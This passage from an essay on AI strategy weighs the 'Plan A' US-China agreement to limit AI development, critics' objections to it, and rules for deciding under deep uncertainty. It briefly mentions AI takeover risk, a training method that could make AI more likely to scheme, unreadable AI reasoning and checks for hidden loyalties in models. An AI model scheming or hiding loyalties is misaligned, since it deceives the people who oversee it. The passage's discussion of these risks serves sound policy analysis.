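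The plan relies on each country's threat to destroy the other's new chips if it cheats. America would put its data centres within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. But if America cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, America would destroy China's. Both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. This would leave China further behind, with about a tenth of America's computing power instead of about half, because each country would have only the old chips it keeps in storage. China might well decide to race instead.

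Nuclear deterrence works if fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking. Plan A requires a country to attack within hours or days, even though it is certain of retaliation. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision, but that would require a lot of trust in AI, and the plan exists because people can't yet trust it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, says it should still help if governments adopt only part of it or carry it out badly (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). This is plausible for inspections and open research, but much less plausible for a deal that pauses software development and lets chips accumulate without a believable threat to destroy them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team included the threat because the other terms would make a later race faster.

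How bad this would be depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented one, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the deal could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

Forethought therefore leans towards doing the opposite, at least at first, by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly. If this went badly, countries could still start building chips, whereas if the other approach went badly, nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of data centres. This is a good use of option value, but it has drawbacks. Better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and they may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and dismantle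 the whole advanced chip industry. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many.

### Would anyone sign it?

Under Plan A, China would see America's research and nearly catch up in computing power, so it would be in a stronger position to win the race if the deal broke down. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, though it also thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises this one. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract Beijing are the ones most likely to put off Washington, while a deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like containment.

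The plan also says little about how the two countries would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, American regulators think this is too dangerous, and the two presidents end up shouting at each other on the phone. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling everything this way, especially when the next step is wrecking each other's economies. Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even this one would improve on the present situation.

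The same critic worries about surveillance, because if most work depends on AI, governments that can inspect data centres can inspect nearly everything. The plan bars anyone from storing people's conversations for up to 100,000 high-end chips' worth of AI use. It offers weaker protection for up to 100 million chips' worth and none for up to 100 billion. Kokotajlo said the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private, and that the risk of surveillance would be worse under most alternatives. But once governments had built the inspection system, they could keep it and drop the privacy rules.

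Even well-meaning regulators might struggle. One commenter trusted governments to control factories and chips, but not ideas, and imagined an American agency with 200 staff, 50 of whom had joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. By the time the agency understands that the method may make AI more likely to scheme, companies in several countries have copied it.

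The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario very implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. If he is right, Plan A would impose huge restrictions to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Nate Soares thinks the plan doesn't go far enough. He doubts it would work as written, but sees much of its value in the evidence it might produce, which could persuade leaders to shut AI development down. *Total research transparency would be nice* makes a similar case for open research, which would let people "learn what's scary and stop doing that".

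### Rules for people without a treaty to sign

Few people will ever negotiate with China, so most need a simpler rule. One is to aim for nearer and narrower results, as Karnofsky's 2025 projects do. An engineer can find out within a year or two whether a security measure keeps thieves out, and so can learn from failure in a way that someone trying to improve the next billion years cannot. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that engineers build devices that could verify a treaty, and that governments protect whistleblowers and track chips. Verification devices would be useful for Plan A, a complete shutdown or a much more modest agreement.

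Donors can also spread their money across several approaches. Suppose that only one of two approaches will turn out to matter, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that the benefit grows with the square root of the money spent on it. A donor who puts all 100 units of money into one approach gets a benefit of 10 if it is the right one and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. A donor who splits the money evenly gets about 7 either way. But if one approach is a campaign to pause AI and the other is a company racing to build it, the two donations may cancel out.

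Personal fit can also help people choose between projects they already have reason to think are good, but it can't help them decide whether a project is good. Suppose that one project has a 52% chance of helping and another has a 51% chance, and that each does as much harm if it fails as good if it succeeds. The expected value per unit of work is 0.04 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Someone three times as productive on the second project would do more good there, with an expected value of 0.06 against 0.04. Skill could easily matter more than such a small difference in the odds, which nobody can measure. But if the second project's chance of helping is really 49%, that person would do three times as much expected harm as someone of ordinary productivity.

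### Doing nothing

Someone who finds all this too uncertain might decide to stay out of AI altogether. This would spare them the guilt of having helped to cause a disaster, but it might still make the future worse. If acting rather than refraining changes the value of the future by somewhere between −1 and +2, then refraining rather than acting changes it by somewhere between −2 and +1, so someone who is clueless about whether acting would help is equally clueless about whether refraining would.

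AI companies will press on if nobody stops them, and pressing on has an expected value of −1 in the earlier table. Doing nothing therefore carries risks too, and it seems safe partly because people think of it as leaving things as they are. A researcher who turns down a job at one of these companies leaves it to somebody else, who may be more careful or less. The researcher then takes another job, which also has unknown long-run effects.

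There can still be good reasons not to take a particular action. It might be irreversible or require breaking a promise. Others with the same evidence might have decided against it, which is a warning sign because of the unilateralist's curse. Many people also believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. These reasons count heavily against publishing the weights of a powerful model, but hardly at all against checking one for hidden loyalties.
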